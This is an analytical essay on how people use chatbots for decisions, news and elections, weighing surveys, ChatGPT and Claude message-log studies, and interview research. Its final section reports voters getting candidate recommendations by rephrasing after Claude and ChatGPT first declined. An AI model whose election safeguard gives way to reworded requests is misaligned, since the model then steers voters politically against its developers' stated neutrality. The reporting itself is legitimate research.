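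The 62% is harder to defend, partly because it is higher than the share of Americans who use a chatbot for any purpose. In Britain, only 28% used generative AI in a given week in mid-2025. Few people face a major life decision every month, so either the respondents were unusual or they counted some fairly minor choices as major. In the same poll, 43% had used AI for budgeting, investment planning or managing debt, and some might well have counted a monthly budget as a major decision. The company doesn't explain in its announcement how it recruited respondents or defined a major decision for them.

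Some companies deliberately survey only AI users. In April 2026, Talker Research surveyed 1,000 "active AI users", defined as people who use Google's AI summaries, about how AI answers affect their decisions and their discovery of brands. This is a reasonable group for a marketer to study, but the survey's percentages aren't shares of all Americans.

The sponsors have something to gain from high figures. Clear Spark Digital sells services that make businesses more visible online, and in its post about the survey it advises businesses to start paying attention to how they appear in AI answers. The post also says the 78.5% figure "tracked with what I see every day", since its author and nearly all of their colleagues use AI tools. This doesn't show that the company altered its results, but a company that expects a high figure and benefits from publishing one has little reason to look for non-users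 or ask a stricter question.

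## What ChatGPT's message logs show

Surveys rely on what people remember and are willing to admit, but a company that runs a chatbot can examine the messages themselves. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) analyzed messages sent to OpenAI's ChatGPT, which about 700 million people a week were using by July 2025. It concluded that ChatGPT "provides economic value through decision support". The paper counts looking things up as a way of supporting decisions, which reconciles its conclusion with surveys in which people mostly report using chatbots to look things up.

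Six of the seven authors were affiliated with OpenAI, which benefits if people think ChatGPT helps them make good decisions. But they published most of the instructions they used to sort the messages, so outsiders can check what each category includes.

### How a program sorted a million messages

The researchers randomly sampled about 1.1 million conversations from between 15 May 2024 and 26 June 2025 and took one message from each. A long conversation about whether to leave a job was therefore no more likely to be selected than a single question about Abraham Lincoln. They weighted the results to match the number of messages people sent each day.

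One AI tool removed names and other identifying details from the messages, and a second model, GPT-5 mini, assigned each message to a category by following written instructions. No person read the messages. The researchers also gave the model the ten previous messages in the conversation, because many messages are unclear on their own. A user who writes "10 more" after asking for cultural activities to do with teenagers, for example, wants ten more activities.

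To check the model's judgement, the researchers compared it with human judgement on conversations from WildChat, a public collection. WildChat's creators gave people free access to a chatbot in return for permission to collect the transcripts, as *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) explains. Chatterji and colleagues report that the model's guesses correlated highly with human ones. But the test was small. In a critical post that shares the paper's title, Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, the blogger notes that it covered only 149 conversations and that the people who labelled them often disagreed about the topic. Their agreement was 0.46 on a scale called kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

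kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For example, if two people would agree on 20% of messages by chance, a kappa of 0.46 means they agreed on about 57% (0.20 + 0.46 × 0.80 = 0.568). When people differ this much, there is often no single right way for a model to classify a message.

The mix of messages in WildChat also differs from the mix in ChatGPT. *How2Everything* (2026) applied the same classifier to WildChat and another public collection. Requests for how-to advice made up 8.5% of ChatGPT messages but 5.5% or less of each public collection. Data analysis was several times more common in both collections than in ChatGPT. A classifier's accuracy on WildChat might therefore differ somewhat from its accuracy on the ChatGPT messages it was meant for.

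Chatterji and colleagues' main sample excludes business and university plans, users who said they were under 18, and anyone who used ChatGPT without logging in. It also excludes deleted conversations, banned or deactivated accounts, and users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train its models on their messages. Leaving out business plans probably understates the share of use that is for work. The effect of leaving out deleted conversations and users who opted out of training is harder to judge, but someone who asks about a divorce or a large debt has more reason than most to delete the conversation. If many do, the sample undercounts consequential personal decisions.

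### Asking, Doing and Expressing

Chatterji and colleagues sorted messages into three categories by what the user wanted. Asking covers requests for facts or guidance that could improve the user's knowledge or decisions, as in "What was the inflation rate last year?" Doing covers requests for ChatGPT to produce something, as in "Rewrite this email to make it more formal". Expressing covers messages that ask for neither information nor a task. If a gardener typed "my roses finally flowered!" and wanted nothing back, her message would count as Expressing.

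| Category | Whole period | July 2024 | Late June 2025 | Work messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | 49% | about 46% | 51.6% | 35% |
| Doing | 40% | about 46% | 34.6% | 56% |
| Expressing | 11% | just under 8% | 13.8% | 9% |

The share of Doing messages fell by a quarter between June 2024 and June 2025, but their number roughly quadrupled because total messages grew from about 451 million to 2.6 billion a day. Over the same year, messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% of the total. At work, people mostly wanted ChatGPT to produce something, and nearly two-thirds of those requests were for help with writing.

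The researchers also sorted messages by topic. Practical Guidance, which includes tutoring, how-to advice and health questions, stayed at about 29% of messages. Writing fell from 36% to 24% between July 2024 and summer 2025, while Seeking Information rose from 14% to 24%. The Seeking Information figure is a share of messages, so it isn't directly comparable with the 86% of American chatbot users who told Pew they search for information.

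The researchers separated Practical Guidance from Seeking Information by whether the answer depends on the user. A question about the Boston Marathon's qualifying times is Seeking Information because the times are the same no matter who asks, while a request for a training plan that fits the user's goals and fitness is Practical Guidance. But a runner deciding whether to enter the race might only need the qualifying time, and one who asks for a training plan has probably already decided to run. So neither category's share of messages measures how many people had a choice to make, even though Practical Guidance sounds closer to decision support.

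### Five messages under two rules

The classifier's instructions include five examples of Asking. We can reclassify them by hand under a stricter rule that counts a message as decision support only if the user names a choice.

| Message | Chatterji and colleagues' rule | Does the user name a choice? |
|---|---|---|
| "What's the difference between correlation and causation?" | Asking | No |
| "Who was president after Lincoln?" | Asking | No |
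| "What should I look for when choosing a health plan during open enrollment?" | Asking | Yes |
| "What was the inflation rate last year?" | Asking | No |
| "How do I create a budget for this quarter?" | Asking | No |

All five messages count under the researchers' rule, but only one (20%) counts under the stricter rule. If real Asking messages followed the same pattern, about 10% of all ChatGPT messages would name a choice (0.20 × 49 = 9.8), compared with the 49% that count as Asking. This is an illustration rather than an estimate, because the researchers wrote the examples to teach a model and didn't draw them at random. One of the other four messages is a doubtful case, because a manager who makes a budget has to choose what to spend money on. Counting it would double the share to 40%.

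Requests for specific facts made up 18.3% of ChatGPT messages, and tutoring made up 10.2%. If all of these were Asking messages and none named a choice, removing them would reduce Asking's 49% share to roughly 21%. The remainder would still include many how-to questions from people who had no decision to make.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) applies an even stricter rule to conversations in which people discussed a charitable donation with an adviser. It counts factual questions, such as how many people the money would help, separately from questions about what to do. It also distinguishes people who asked "what should I do?" from people who had a sum in mind and wanted an opinion on it. Under this rule, even the question about health plans would not count as asking what to do, because the user asks what to look for, not which plan to take.

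Stricter rules also exclude real decisions, like the gardener's when she asked only whether her swelling was serious. Some users also consult ChatGPT about a choice in messages that count as Doing. A father who asks for a table comparing two health plans, with the cheaper one marked, is making a choice, but his message counts as Doing because he wants ChatGPT to produce something. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge a similar overlap. They count a request for advice on recovering from a sports injury as Asking, but a request for a printable recovery plan as Doing.

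Small changes in wording can also change a message's category. The blogger Thoughtful Technologist tested the published classification instructions and found that they labeled "Could you tell me how this email should look more professional?" as Asking, although the user presumably wanted a better email. The blogger would prefer categories based on the chatbot's role, including an adviser category for questions such as "Should I do X or Y?" This would separate requests for advice from requests for facts, which the existing categories don't.

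Even with better categories, the logs wouldn't show what people did after reading the answer. The closest measure is satisfaction, which a model estimated from signs of pleasure or annoyance in the user's next message. Asking messages scored higher than Doing messages. But people can be pleased with bad advice, and according to Thoughtful Technologist, the human raters hardly agreed on which exchanges had gone well (a kappa of 0.13).

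### The economic case for calling it decision support

Chatterji and colleagues, who are economists and data scientists, defined Asking so broadly because they were interested in how ChatGPT makes workers more productive. Most earlier research had treated AI as a substitute for workers, writing the report or the code itself. They argue that ChatGPT also helps people who still do the work themselves, because better information improves decisions, and better decisions raise productivity in jobs that depend on knowledge.

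Suppose an engineer has to choose between two alloys for a ship's pump and asks ChatGPT how each one corrodes in salt water. A correct answer could prevent an expensive failure, even though it isn't something the engineer can hand to the client. An economist would value the answer for the decision it improves, even if the engineer never tells ChatGPT about the choice. Management theorists in the 1970s counted information retrieval as decision support for much the same reason.

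The logs offer some support for this argument, because educated people in highly paid professions send relatively more Asking messages at work. Chatterji and colleagues say their findings fit best with a model by the economists Ide and Talamas, in which AI can be either a co-worker that produces output or a co-pilot that advises a human problem-solver.

They also matched messages to the work activities in O*NET, the U.S. government's database of occupations. Of the work-related messages, 14.9% fell under "making decisions and solving problems" and 9.3% under "getting information". Of all messages, 8.5% fell under the first activity and 19.3% under the second. The 14.9% figure is better evidence for decision support at work than the Asking share, because O*NET lists getting information as a separate activity. But the category still combines decisions with other problems, much as the Italian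 survey's "problem solving" category did, so it might include an accountant's messages about fixing a broken spreadsheet formula.

The argument is weaker as an account of what ChatGPT achieves. Chatterji and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone's decisions or output improved, and they say only that ChatGPT "likely" makes workers more productive. Asking is also less common at work, where the argument mainly applies, than overall. Their definition makes sense for a study of where ChatGPT's economic value might come from, but it is too broad to show how often people consult ChatGPT about a choice, because it includes questions such as who succeeded Lincoln.

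### What newer logs show

OpenAI now publishes similar figures regularly. Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that the company classifies a million messages a month from adults on consumer plans, using the same instructions as the 2025 paper. In September 2026, Practical Guidance was the largest topic at 28.1%, and Writing had fallen to 21.4%. Seeking Information accounted for about one message in five (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Data*) and had risen less than the earlier data suggested.

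In the new series, the share of messages related to work fell from 51.6% in July 2024 to 32.2% in September 2026. Chatterji and colleagues put the share at 27% in June 2025, but the two series shouldn't be joined, because that would make the share appear to have grown.

OpenAI has also described Asking in different ways. The introduction to the 2025 paper describes it as seeking information or clarification "to inform a decision", while the page for *Signals individual data* (2026) describes it only as seeking information or clarification from ChatGPT. The classifier's instructions haven't changed, so the same messages can appear as decision support in one document and as requests for information in the other.

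The newer data does show growth in requests for advice at work, which rose from 5.5% to 9.0% of American work use in a year. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that decisions were the largest category of work use in the United States in September 2026, with 21.6% of requests.

The clearest count of people asking what to do in their own lives comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. Anthropic then used a model to find conversations in which people asked what they specifically should do, with questions such as "Should I…?" or "What do I do about…?", and excluded requests for objective information or general opinions. This rule is close to the stricter one above, and about 6% of the 639,000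 conversations (37,657) met it.

| Subject of the guidance | Share of guidance conversations |
|---|---|
| Health and wellness | 27% |
| Professional life and career | 26% |
| Relationships | 12% |
| Personal finance | 11% |

Six percent of conversations can involve far more than 6% of people, so a small share of conversations is no evidence that few people consult chatbots about their lives. If every conversation had a 6% chance of being a request for guidance, someone who had 20 conversations would have a 71% chance of making at least one such request (1 − 0.94²⁰ = 0.71). The true share of people who do so is probably lower, because some users ask for guidance repeatedly and others never do.

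Claude's users aren't typical chatbot users. Chatterji and colleagues cite earlier research in which 33% of work-related Claude conversations concerned computer programming, compared with 4.2% of all ChatGPT messages. People who come to a chatbot for code may ask it for guidance less often. The Anthropic researchers used a model to sort the conversations and checked only a small subset by hand. They acknowledge that transcripts don't show how people acted afterwards. In 22% of the guidance conversations, people mentioned having sought help from friends, family, professionals or other digital sources. Some said they were asking Claude because they couldn't reach or afford a professional.

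OpenAI's own figure for ChatGPT may be higher. The New York Times reported on 29 November 2026 that an internal company document puts requests for life advice at about 15% of ChatGPT conversations (Faisal, 2026, *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*). An employee gave the document to the newspaper, and OpenAI hasn't published the figure. "Life advice" may also be a broader category than Anthropic's, since a person can ask for advice on making friends without facing a particular choice.

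Nearly half of those conversations concerned relationships and other interpersonal problems, which would be about 7% of all conversations. In the 2025 paper, only 1.9% of messages came under "relationships and personal reflection". People may have begun to ask more about their relationships, but part of the difference probably comes from the categories. The 2025 scheme allowed only one topic per message, so if someone asked for help wording a text to an ex-husband, the classifier could have filed the request under personal writing.

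Researchers outside the companies have also collected conversations, and some have separated advice from information. *compar:IA* (2026), a French government project, sorted more than 175,000 conversations and found four main types: learning, advice seeking, content generation and information retrieval. Most of the health conversations were requests for advice. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* used 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations shared by a panel of volunteers in the United States. Health was the largest subject, at one conversation in ten. Together these findings suggest that a good deal of the advice people seek is about health, though French users of a government website may differ from American volunteers.

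People in poorer countries may use ChatGPT differently. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which has the same main title as the 2025 paper, analyzed 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Information seeking declined only modestly over three years, and people didn't hand over more tasks to ChatGPT. Conversations in which people disclosed something personal while making a concrete request grew to at least a fifth of use. The researchers derived topics from the conversations instead of using a fixed list of categories, which would have hidden needs such as help with religion and with earning money online.

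In August 2026, Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* reported that more than half of the Claude conversations in a new study involved "delegating consequential tasks". According to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR, had each studied about 250,000 conversations. The groups received summaries rather than the conversations themselves, and Anthropic had the final say over which data to share.

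People can delegate a consequential task without delegating the decisions behind it. A lease has legal consequences, but a landlord who has Claude draft one still chooses the tenant and sets the rent. Letting Claude choose among the applicants would be delegating a decision.

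## News: asking chatbots about current events

Most people who follow the news don't have to act on it, and many who ask a chatbot about current events only want information. But some ask which sources to believe, and others want to know what to do about a new tariff or visa rule.

In the largest survey on the subject, the *Digital News Report 2026* (Reuters Institute, 2026), YouGov questioned almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Of these, 10% had used an AI chatbot for news in the previous week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% called AI their main source of news, so roughly nine in ten weekly users must rely mainly on something else. These figures exclude AI search summaries, which many more people see.

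### Who gets news from chatbots, and where

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the report, breaks the 10% down by age, interest in news and political position. The figure for people aged 25 to 34 comes from Tobitt (2026), in *Publishing trends for 2026*.

| Group | Used a chatbot for news in the past week |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 10% |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 17% |
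| Aged 25 to 34 | 15% |
| Oldest age group | 5% |
| Extremely interested in news | 19% |
| Not very interested in news | 7% |
| Very left-wing | 16% |
| Very right-wing | 15% |

Interest in news matters about as much as age. In the Reuters Institute podcast episode *How people are using AI chatbots for news* (2026), Amy Ross Arguedas, a co-author of the report, says interest matters because getting news from a chatbot takes effort. Users have to open it and type something in, whereas people on social media often come across news without looking for it. Ross Arguedas also thinks interest explains the high figures at both political extremes, since people there tend to follow the news more closely. That is plausible, but the percentages alone can't separate the effects of politics and interest.

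Use of chatbots for news grew most in parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and in Southern and Eastern Europe, where more people already get news through social media and video platforms. According to Tobitt, it doubled to 12% in Greece and 14% in South Korea. It stayed at 4% in the UK, the lowest of any market, and at 6% in the US.

A newer survey does show growth in the US. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of American adults told Pew in August 2026 that they get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025. The share who never do fell from 75% to 65%. YouGov had done its interviews in January and February, so some of the growth may have come later in the year. The Reuters Institute's survey could also have missed a small rise. It had about 2,000 respondents per market on average, and with samples of that size a one-point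 change between years could easily be due to chance.

Pew's figures depend heavily on how it asks the question. In February, it asked chatbot users a yes-or-no question, and those who said they use chatbots for news made up 13% of all adults. In August, it offered a choice of four frequencies, and 35% of adults picked something other than "never", though more than half of those picked "rarely". The gap is probably due to people who have asked a chatbot about the news once or twice and say no when the only other answer is yes, rather than to use nearly tripling in six months.

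### Asking questions, getting summaries and judging sources

The Reuters Institute also asked people who use chatbots for news what they use them for. Across 45 markets, 42% ask follow-up questions about a story, 35% ask for the latest news, 34% ask for summaries and 30% ask the chatbot to make news easier to understand. Asking follow-up questions was the most common use in 33 of the markets. In Taiwan and South Korea, where many people are used to apps and portals that collect news from different outlets, the most common use was getting the latest news, and in Canada and the UK it was summarising.

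A third (33%) of people who use chatbots for news ask them to judge how reliable a news source is. That is about 3% of everyone surveyed, since only one person in ten uses chatbots for news. The true share may be a little lower, because Tobitt describes the option as asking a chatbot to "find or evaluate" a source, and some people may only have wanted help finding one.

People who ask a chatbot whether a news source is reliable hand it part of a judgement. Suppose a man reads on an unfamiliar website that his bank is close to collapse. He could ask a chatbot who owns the site and whether it has published false stories before, then make up his own mind. If he asks whether the site is reliable, the answer reflects a choice about which of those facts matter and how much. That answer may determine whether he moves his savings and whether he believes the next story he reads there, though he can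 still read the chatbot's reasons and ignore its verdict.

Asking chatbots to judge news sources ranks highly as a use in Hong Kong and Turkey, which score low on press freedom, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. People there have more reason to doubt a news source and may have fewer ways to check it. However, chatbots aren't fully independent of the press they are asked to judge, because developers train them partly on news coverage and they often search news sites for answers.

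When the Reuters Institute asked why people use chatbots for news, 42% said they wanted more depth or explanation and 39% said it was faster than other ways of getting news. People also use chatbots to compile stories from different outlets (35%) and to translate news into their preferred language (33%). None of the reported reasons is about making a decision.

News is also a small part of what people ask AI about. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) describes a newer edition of the institute's six-country survey on generative AI, which now covers nine countries. In the original six, 9% had used AI for news in the past week, up from 6% in 2025 and 3% in 2024, while 20% had asked it for advice. People who say they get "information" from AI are therefore more likely to have asked for advice than for news.

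### Does trust lead to use?

Across the 48 markets, 37% of people trust most news most of the time, but only 20% trust news from AI chatbots. Among users the figure is 44%, compared with 17% of non-users. "Users" here probably means people who use chatbots for news, because the percentages fit together only if users make up about 11% of the sample. If *u* is the share of users:

44*u* + 17(1 − *u*) = 20, so *u* = 3 ÷ 27 = 0.11

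Taking users as 10% of the sample, we can divide everyone into four groups.

| | Use chatbots for news | Don't use them for news | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust news from chatbots | 4.4% | 15.6% | 20% |
| Don't say they trust it | 5.6% | 74.4% | 80% |
| Total | 10% | 90% | 100% |

People who trust news from chatbots are about three times as likely to get news from them (22% versus 7%). Still, most people who trust chatbot news don't use it, and more than half of those who use it don't say they trust it, though some of them may have no firm opinion.

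Across countries, too, more people tend to use chatbots where more people trust the news they give. The correlation on the institute's chart is much stronger than on a similar chart for social media. Tobitt reports that in the UK, which has the lowest use, just 6% trust AI answers.

Neither pattern shows whether trust or use comes first. People who already trust chatbots may be more willing to ask them about the news, or people may try a chatbot out of curiosity and come to trust it because the answers seem good. Disappointed users may also give up, and the survey would then count them as non-users. The remaining users would be more trusting even if using a chatbot had never raised anyone's trust. Something else could also increase both trust and use. For example, someone who gets most of their news through apps and social media may find a chatbot more familiar and more believable than a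 newspaper reader does.

The Reuters Institute leans towards the view that trust leads people to use chatbots for news, rather than the reverse, because it sees using a chatbot for news as a deliberate choice. The British figures give this some support. If 6% of all British people trust AI answers, the share among those who don't use chatbots for news can't be much above 6%, compared with 17% of non-users worldwide. Getting news from a chatbot can't explain that gap, because none of these people currently do it. But many of them may have formed their opinion by using chatbots for recipes or work. To settle the question, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, or give chatbots to some people at random and see whether their trust changed.

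The reasons people give for using AI have more to do with convenience than trust. In the nine-country survey, 64% chose faster and easier answers as a reason, 56% chose being able to ask in ordinary language, and only 21% said AI gives them more reliable information than other sources. However, Simon reports that 72% of people who use AI for news trust it. Perhaps people need some trust in a chatbot before they will use it at all, and speed then determines how often they do. The 72% is much higher than the 44% in the *Digital News Report*, possibly because people think better of answers they have received themselves than of "news from AI chatbots" in general. The two surveys also cover different countries.

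### How many people click through to the source

A reader can check a chatbot's account of the news by opening the articles it links to. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked how often people do this, 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from chatbots, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. All three figures are shares of everyone asked, including people who never use a chatbot for news, so the 4% does not measure how often chatbot news users click through.

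Only 9% of people in those markets use chatbots for news, so the 4% who say they click through regularly are close to half of those users (4 ÷ 9 = 0.44). Tobitt gives the share as 42%, ranging from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. The equivalent share for social media is lower, at roughly a third (17 ÷ 54 = 0.31), since about 54% of people across all 48 markets get news from social and video platforms. This estimate is rough because the 17% and the 54% cover different sets of markets, but there is no sign here that people who get news from chatbots click less often than people who get it from social media.

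Chatbot users seem to click through for somewhat different reasons than search and social media users. Wanting more detail was the most common reason in all three groups, but 51% of chatbot users who click through gave it, compared with 59% of search users and 60% of social media users. Chatbot users were more likely to say they wanted to verify the news or find out more about its source.

These findings rely on what people say they do. Ross Arguedas warns that respondents may not remember how often they click, or may give the answer that makes them look careful. Researchers who watched people use chatbots saw much less clicking than people report.

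### Fifty-three people who wanted news they could act on

*Action, Ease & Personalization* (Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews that the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation, held with 27 people in the US and 26 in India in October 2025. During an hour-long video call, each person shared their screen and talked through what they were doing as they asked a chatbot questions. They also opened and explained old conversations. This method depends less on memory than a survey does, although people could still choose what to show.

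The researchers sorted people's reasons for seeking information into four needs: to act or decide, to know what is going on, to understand it, and to feel something. The need to act or decide was the most common reason for using a chatbot. All 53 people talked at length about wanting information they could act on, and almost all usually started with a chatbot when they wanted it. They asked what tariffs and visa changes would mean for their work and how world events might affect their investments, and one American asked whom to vote for. Nobody relied on chatbots alone to find out what was happening, and only one American regularly asked for the latest headlines, compared with at least six people in India.

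In the Queensland interviews, only two of 21 students said they would ask AI for decision support. This differs from CNTI's finding partly because CNTI accepted only people who used chatbots at least weekly and followed the news at least somewhat closely. Of its 53 participants, 42 used chatbots every day and 41 had a university degree. CNTI's researchers also used a different definition, classifying requests by why people asked rather than what they asked for, and their category includes travel itineraries and working out how much protein someone has eaten. The researchers warn that their interviews can't show how common any behaviour is, so the finding describes only these 53 people.

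Sometimes the chatbot gave advice without being asked. One American asked about the status of the government shutdown, and ChatGPT's answer included advice to go to food pantries and stock up. Another asked for news about H-1B visas, which let American employers hire skilled foreign workers, and the reply ended with an offer to summarise how the changes would affect people in that person's position. Several Americans said they liked this. A researcher classifying these messages by their wording would count both as requests for information.

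Some of the Indian interviewees also asked for predictions. Two asked for forecasts of Bitcoin prices and market swings and traded on them immediately. A third, who had lost money by following a chatbot's advice, still asked which kinds of shares would do well but was now highly sceptical of the answers. American interviewees more often asked which indicators or sources to watch, and made their own predictions.

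CNTI published part of one such exchange. An Indian user following the cryptocurrency market asked three chatbots how long Jerome Powell would remain chair of the US Federal Reserve, which sets American interest rates. The user kept asking for shorter answers and finally demanded a yes or no. ChatGPT said yes, he was very likely to stay until his term ended in May 2026. Google's AI Mode said the question was too complex for a yes or no, which the user took as a sign that Google was involved in politics. The user preferred ChatGPT because "it was advising me". Google's cautious answer was arguably better, but it made this user trust Google less.

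Most people took the presence of links as proof that an answer was accurate and rarely opened them. One American saw no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to". If most users think this way, the true share who always or often click through is probably lower than the 42% who told the Reuters Institute that they do.

People did check chatbots' answers when the stakes were high. One American who wanted to know their rights during immigration raids went back and forth between ChatGPT, Gemini and law firms' websites, and some Indians used chatbots to learn visa requirements but confirmed the steps on official sites. People also checked answers that conflicted with what they already believed. One Indian interviewee checked whether ChatGPT's answers about gold prices matched their own thinking. Checking answers this way can catch some mistakes, but it misses any that fit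 the user's expectations.

CNTI's interviewees most often checked an answer by putting the same question to a second chatbot. This was among the least common methods in the American survey by Warren and colleagues. CNTI's interviewees were heavier users, and many had access to several chatbots. But two chatbots can give the same wrong answer, especially if they draw on the same articles.

Well over half of the interviewees remembered getting inaccurate information from a chatbot at least once, and none had stopped using chatbots because of it. Haner reports that in Pew's August survey, 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots said they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. The interviewees who caught a mistake during the sessions, such as being given last year's football schedule or month-old articles about a fast-moving story, already knew the subject well. Someone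 asking about an unfamiliar visa rule would have been less likely to notice an error.

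## Elections: political information and the choice of a candidate

People can follow politics without making a decision, but voters have to choose a candidate. Researchers studying elections can therefore ask separately whether people use chatbots to learn about politics and whether they use them to decide how to vote, which most surveys about chatbots don't do.

### Britain in 2024

In July 2024, Britain held its first general election since the launch of ChatGPT. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reports a survey of a representative sample of 2,499 adults from around that time. In the survey, 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of all eligible voters, had used a chatbot to look for information directly relevant to their electoral choice. These figures suggest that about 41% of eligible voters used chatbots at all (13 ÷ 32 ≈ 0.41).

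This information might be a party's position on income tax or a candidate's voting record. People can look up either without asking which party to support. The 13% therefore includes everyone who used a chatbot to prepare for the decision, and an unknown share of them asked for advice on how to vote.

The institute also ran randomised trials with 2,858 people in the UK to test whether chatbots leave voters misinformed. Participants rated how far they agreed with true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice reform and vaccines. They then researched two of these issues, chosen at random, with either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the claims again. On the issues they had researched, people believed the true claims more and the false claims less, by almost the same amount whether they had used a chatbot or a search engine. This held for all four issues, even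 when the researchers had told the chatbots to be more persuasive.

The trials took place in one country, used short sessions, and tested a few models that newer ones have since replaced. They measured knowledge of issues, but a voter who knows more about immigration still has to decide how much it matters and which party to trust with it.

### American polls before the 2026 midterms

Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) reports a March 2026 poll of 1,000 American adults, in which 44% used chatbots to inform themselves about politics. Respondents could pick more than one reason, and 24% of all adults polled used chatbots to check something they had seen or heard, 23% to learn more about a current issue, 13% to make sense of recent events and 8% to gather material for winning an argument. In a separate question, 37% said they would be comfortable using a chatbot to help decide which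 candidate to vote for in the midterms, and 63% said they would not.

The difference between the 44% and the 37% doesn't measure how many people stop short of asking for advice, because the first figure is about what people did and the second is about what they were comfortable doing. The poll also doesn't show how many people had asked for such advice, because none of the reasons on Verasight's list was about choosing a candidate.

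The 44% is probably too high. Among people aged 65 or over, 35.5% gave a reason for using chatbots to learn about politics, but only 23% of that age group said in a Pew survey a month earlier that they used chatbots at all. Verasight's question began "When using AI chatbots to inform yourself about politics", which assumes that respondents do. Those who didn't had to pick an answer that contradicted the question, and some may have picked a reason instead.

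Even so, the poll suggests that older people are more reluctant to let a chatbot help them choose a candidate. Among those aged 65 or over, about 36% said they used chatbots for political information, but 22% were comfortable with letting one help them choose, a gap of about 14 percentage points. Among people aged 30 to 49, the figures were 53% and 48%, a gap of 5 points.

Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May poll in which the polling firm Change Research surveyed 1,892 people, recruited through online advertisements and text messages and weighted to represent registered voters. Only 15% said they were very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates (21% of voters under 35 and 8% of those over 65), and 58% said they were very unlikely to. But 62% expected to use Google Search, where they might read an AI summary without asking for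 one.

Caucus AI is right arithmetically that 15% of voters is enough to decide a close race, but voters who were undecided between the parties were less likely to plan on using a chatbot (9%) than those who already supported Democrats (15%) or Republicans (17%). Undecided voters were also less likely to plan on using each of the other sources in the poll.

Trust in chatbots was also low. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) surveyed a probability sample of 1,036 adults in July and August, and 7% trusted chatbots a great deal or quite a bit for information about the government. That was the lowest figure for any of 15 sources, though even the highest, for public television and radio, was only 27%. To check whether news about the midterms was true, 37% went first to an internet search and 4% to a chatbot. Still, 11% got information about the government from a chatbot at least once a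 day, so some people must have used them for this without trusting them much.

| Survey | Who the percentages describe | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, 2024 | Eligible UK voters | Used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote | 13% |
| Verasight, March 2026 | U.S. adults | Use chatbots for political information | 44% |
| Verasight, March 2026 | U.S. adults | Would be comfortable with a chatbot's help in choosing a candidate | 37% |
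| Caucus AI, May 2026 | U.S. registered voters | Likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% |
| AP-NORC, July–August 2026 | U.S. adults | Check midterm news with a chatbot first | 4% |

### What people asked Claude as the election approached

Data from Claude suggest that people ask more about politics when they have a vote to cast. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026) analysed data that Anthropic had released on conversations in April and May. Politics and public records accounted for about half a percent of American conversations, roughly the same as home furnishing. In the eight states in the data that held primary elections in May, the share of political conversations rose by about a fifth compared with 22 states that voted later.

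Nearly half of the political conversations ended in an explanation and over a fifth in an analysis or summary. Only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation. But this figure describes what Claude produced, and Anthropic trains Claude not to steer people politically. If someone asked whom to vote for and got a balanced account of each candidate, the conversation would probably count as an explanation.

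Figures on what people asked for are lower still. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations from the last week of September. Of all the conversations, about 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% were requests for a voting recommendation. That is roughly one in fifty election conversations, though because of rounding the share could be between one in a hundred and one in thirty-four.

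Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that by Election Day in November, more than 5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, about ten times the share in September. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood on an issue, but requests for help comparing options or deciding how to vote were far more common for judicial races and ballot measures.

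### Why voters might hold back

Voters may be reluctant partly because a chatbot can report what two candidates have said about rents and policing but can't tell them which issue matters more. A vote also has no outcome that would show the voter was right, in the way that a patient's recovery might support a choice of treatment. And some people feel they should do the work themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *'Who should I vote for?'* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, quotes a Georgia voter who asked ChatGPT which candidate in the Republican primary for governor was the most libertarian. The voter later said, "I felt a bit lazy for not doing more".

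Chatbots also often decline to choose a candidate for users. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes ChatGPT as objective by default and says it should not hide relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge users in one direction. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) similarly says Claude should help people reach their own conclusions. When users ask where or when to vote, both companies point them to information from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan organisation.

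Users often get advice by rephrasing the question. A Los Angeles Democrat sent Claude a photograph of her ballot and asked whom to vote for, and Claude declined. When she asked it to find well-regarded progressive groups and help her vote strategically, it advised her to support the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass. ChatGPT also resisted the Georgia voter's question at first, but suggested a candidate once he asked it to go by voting history. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a West Virginia man who had once been flatly refused. In September, ChatGPT told him it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could research candidates using criteria he chose, and he went through his ballot with it for hours.

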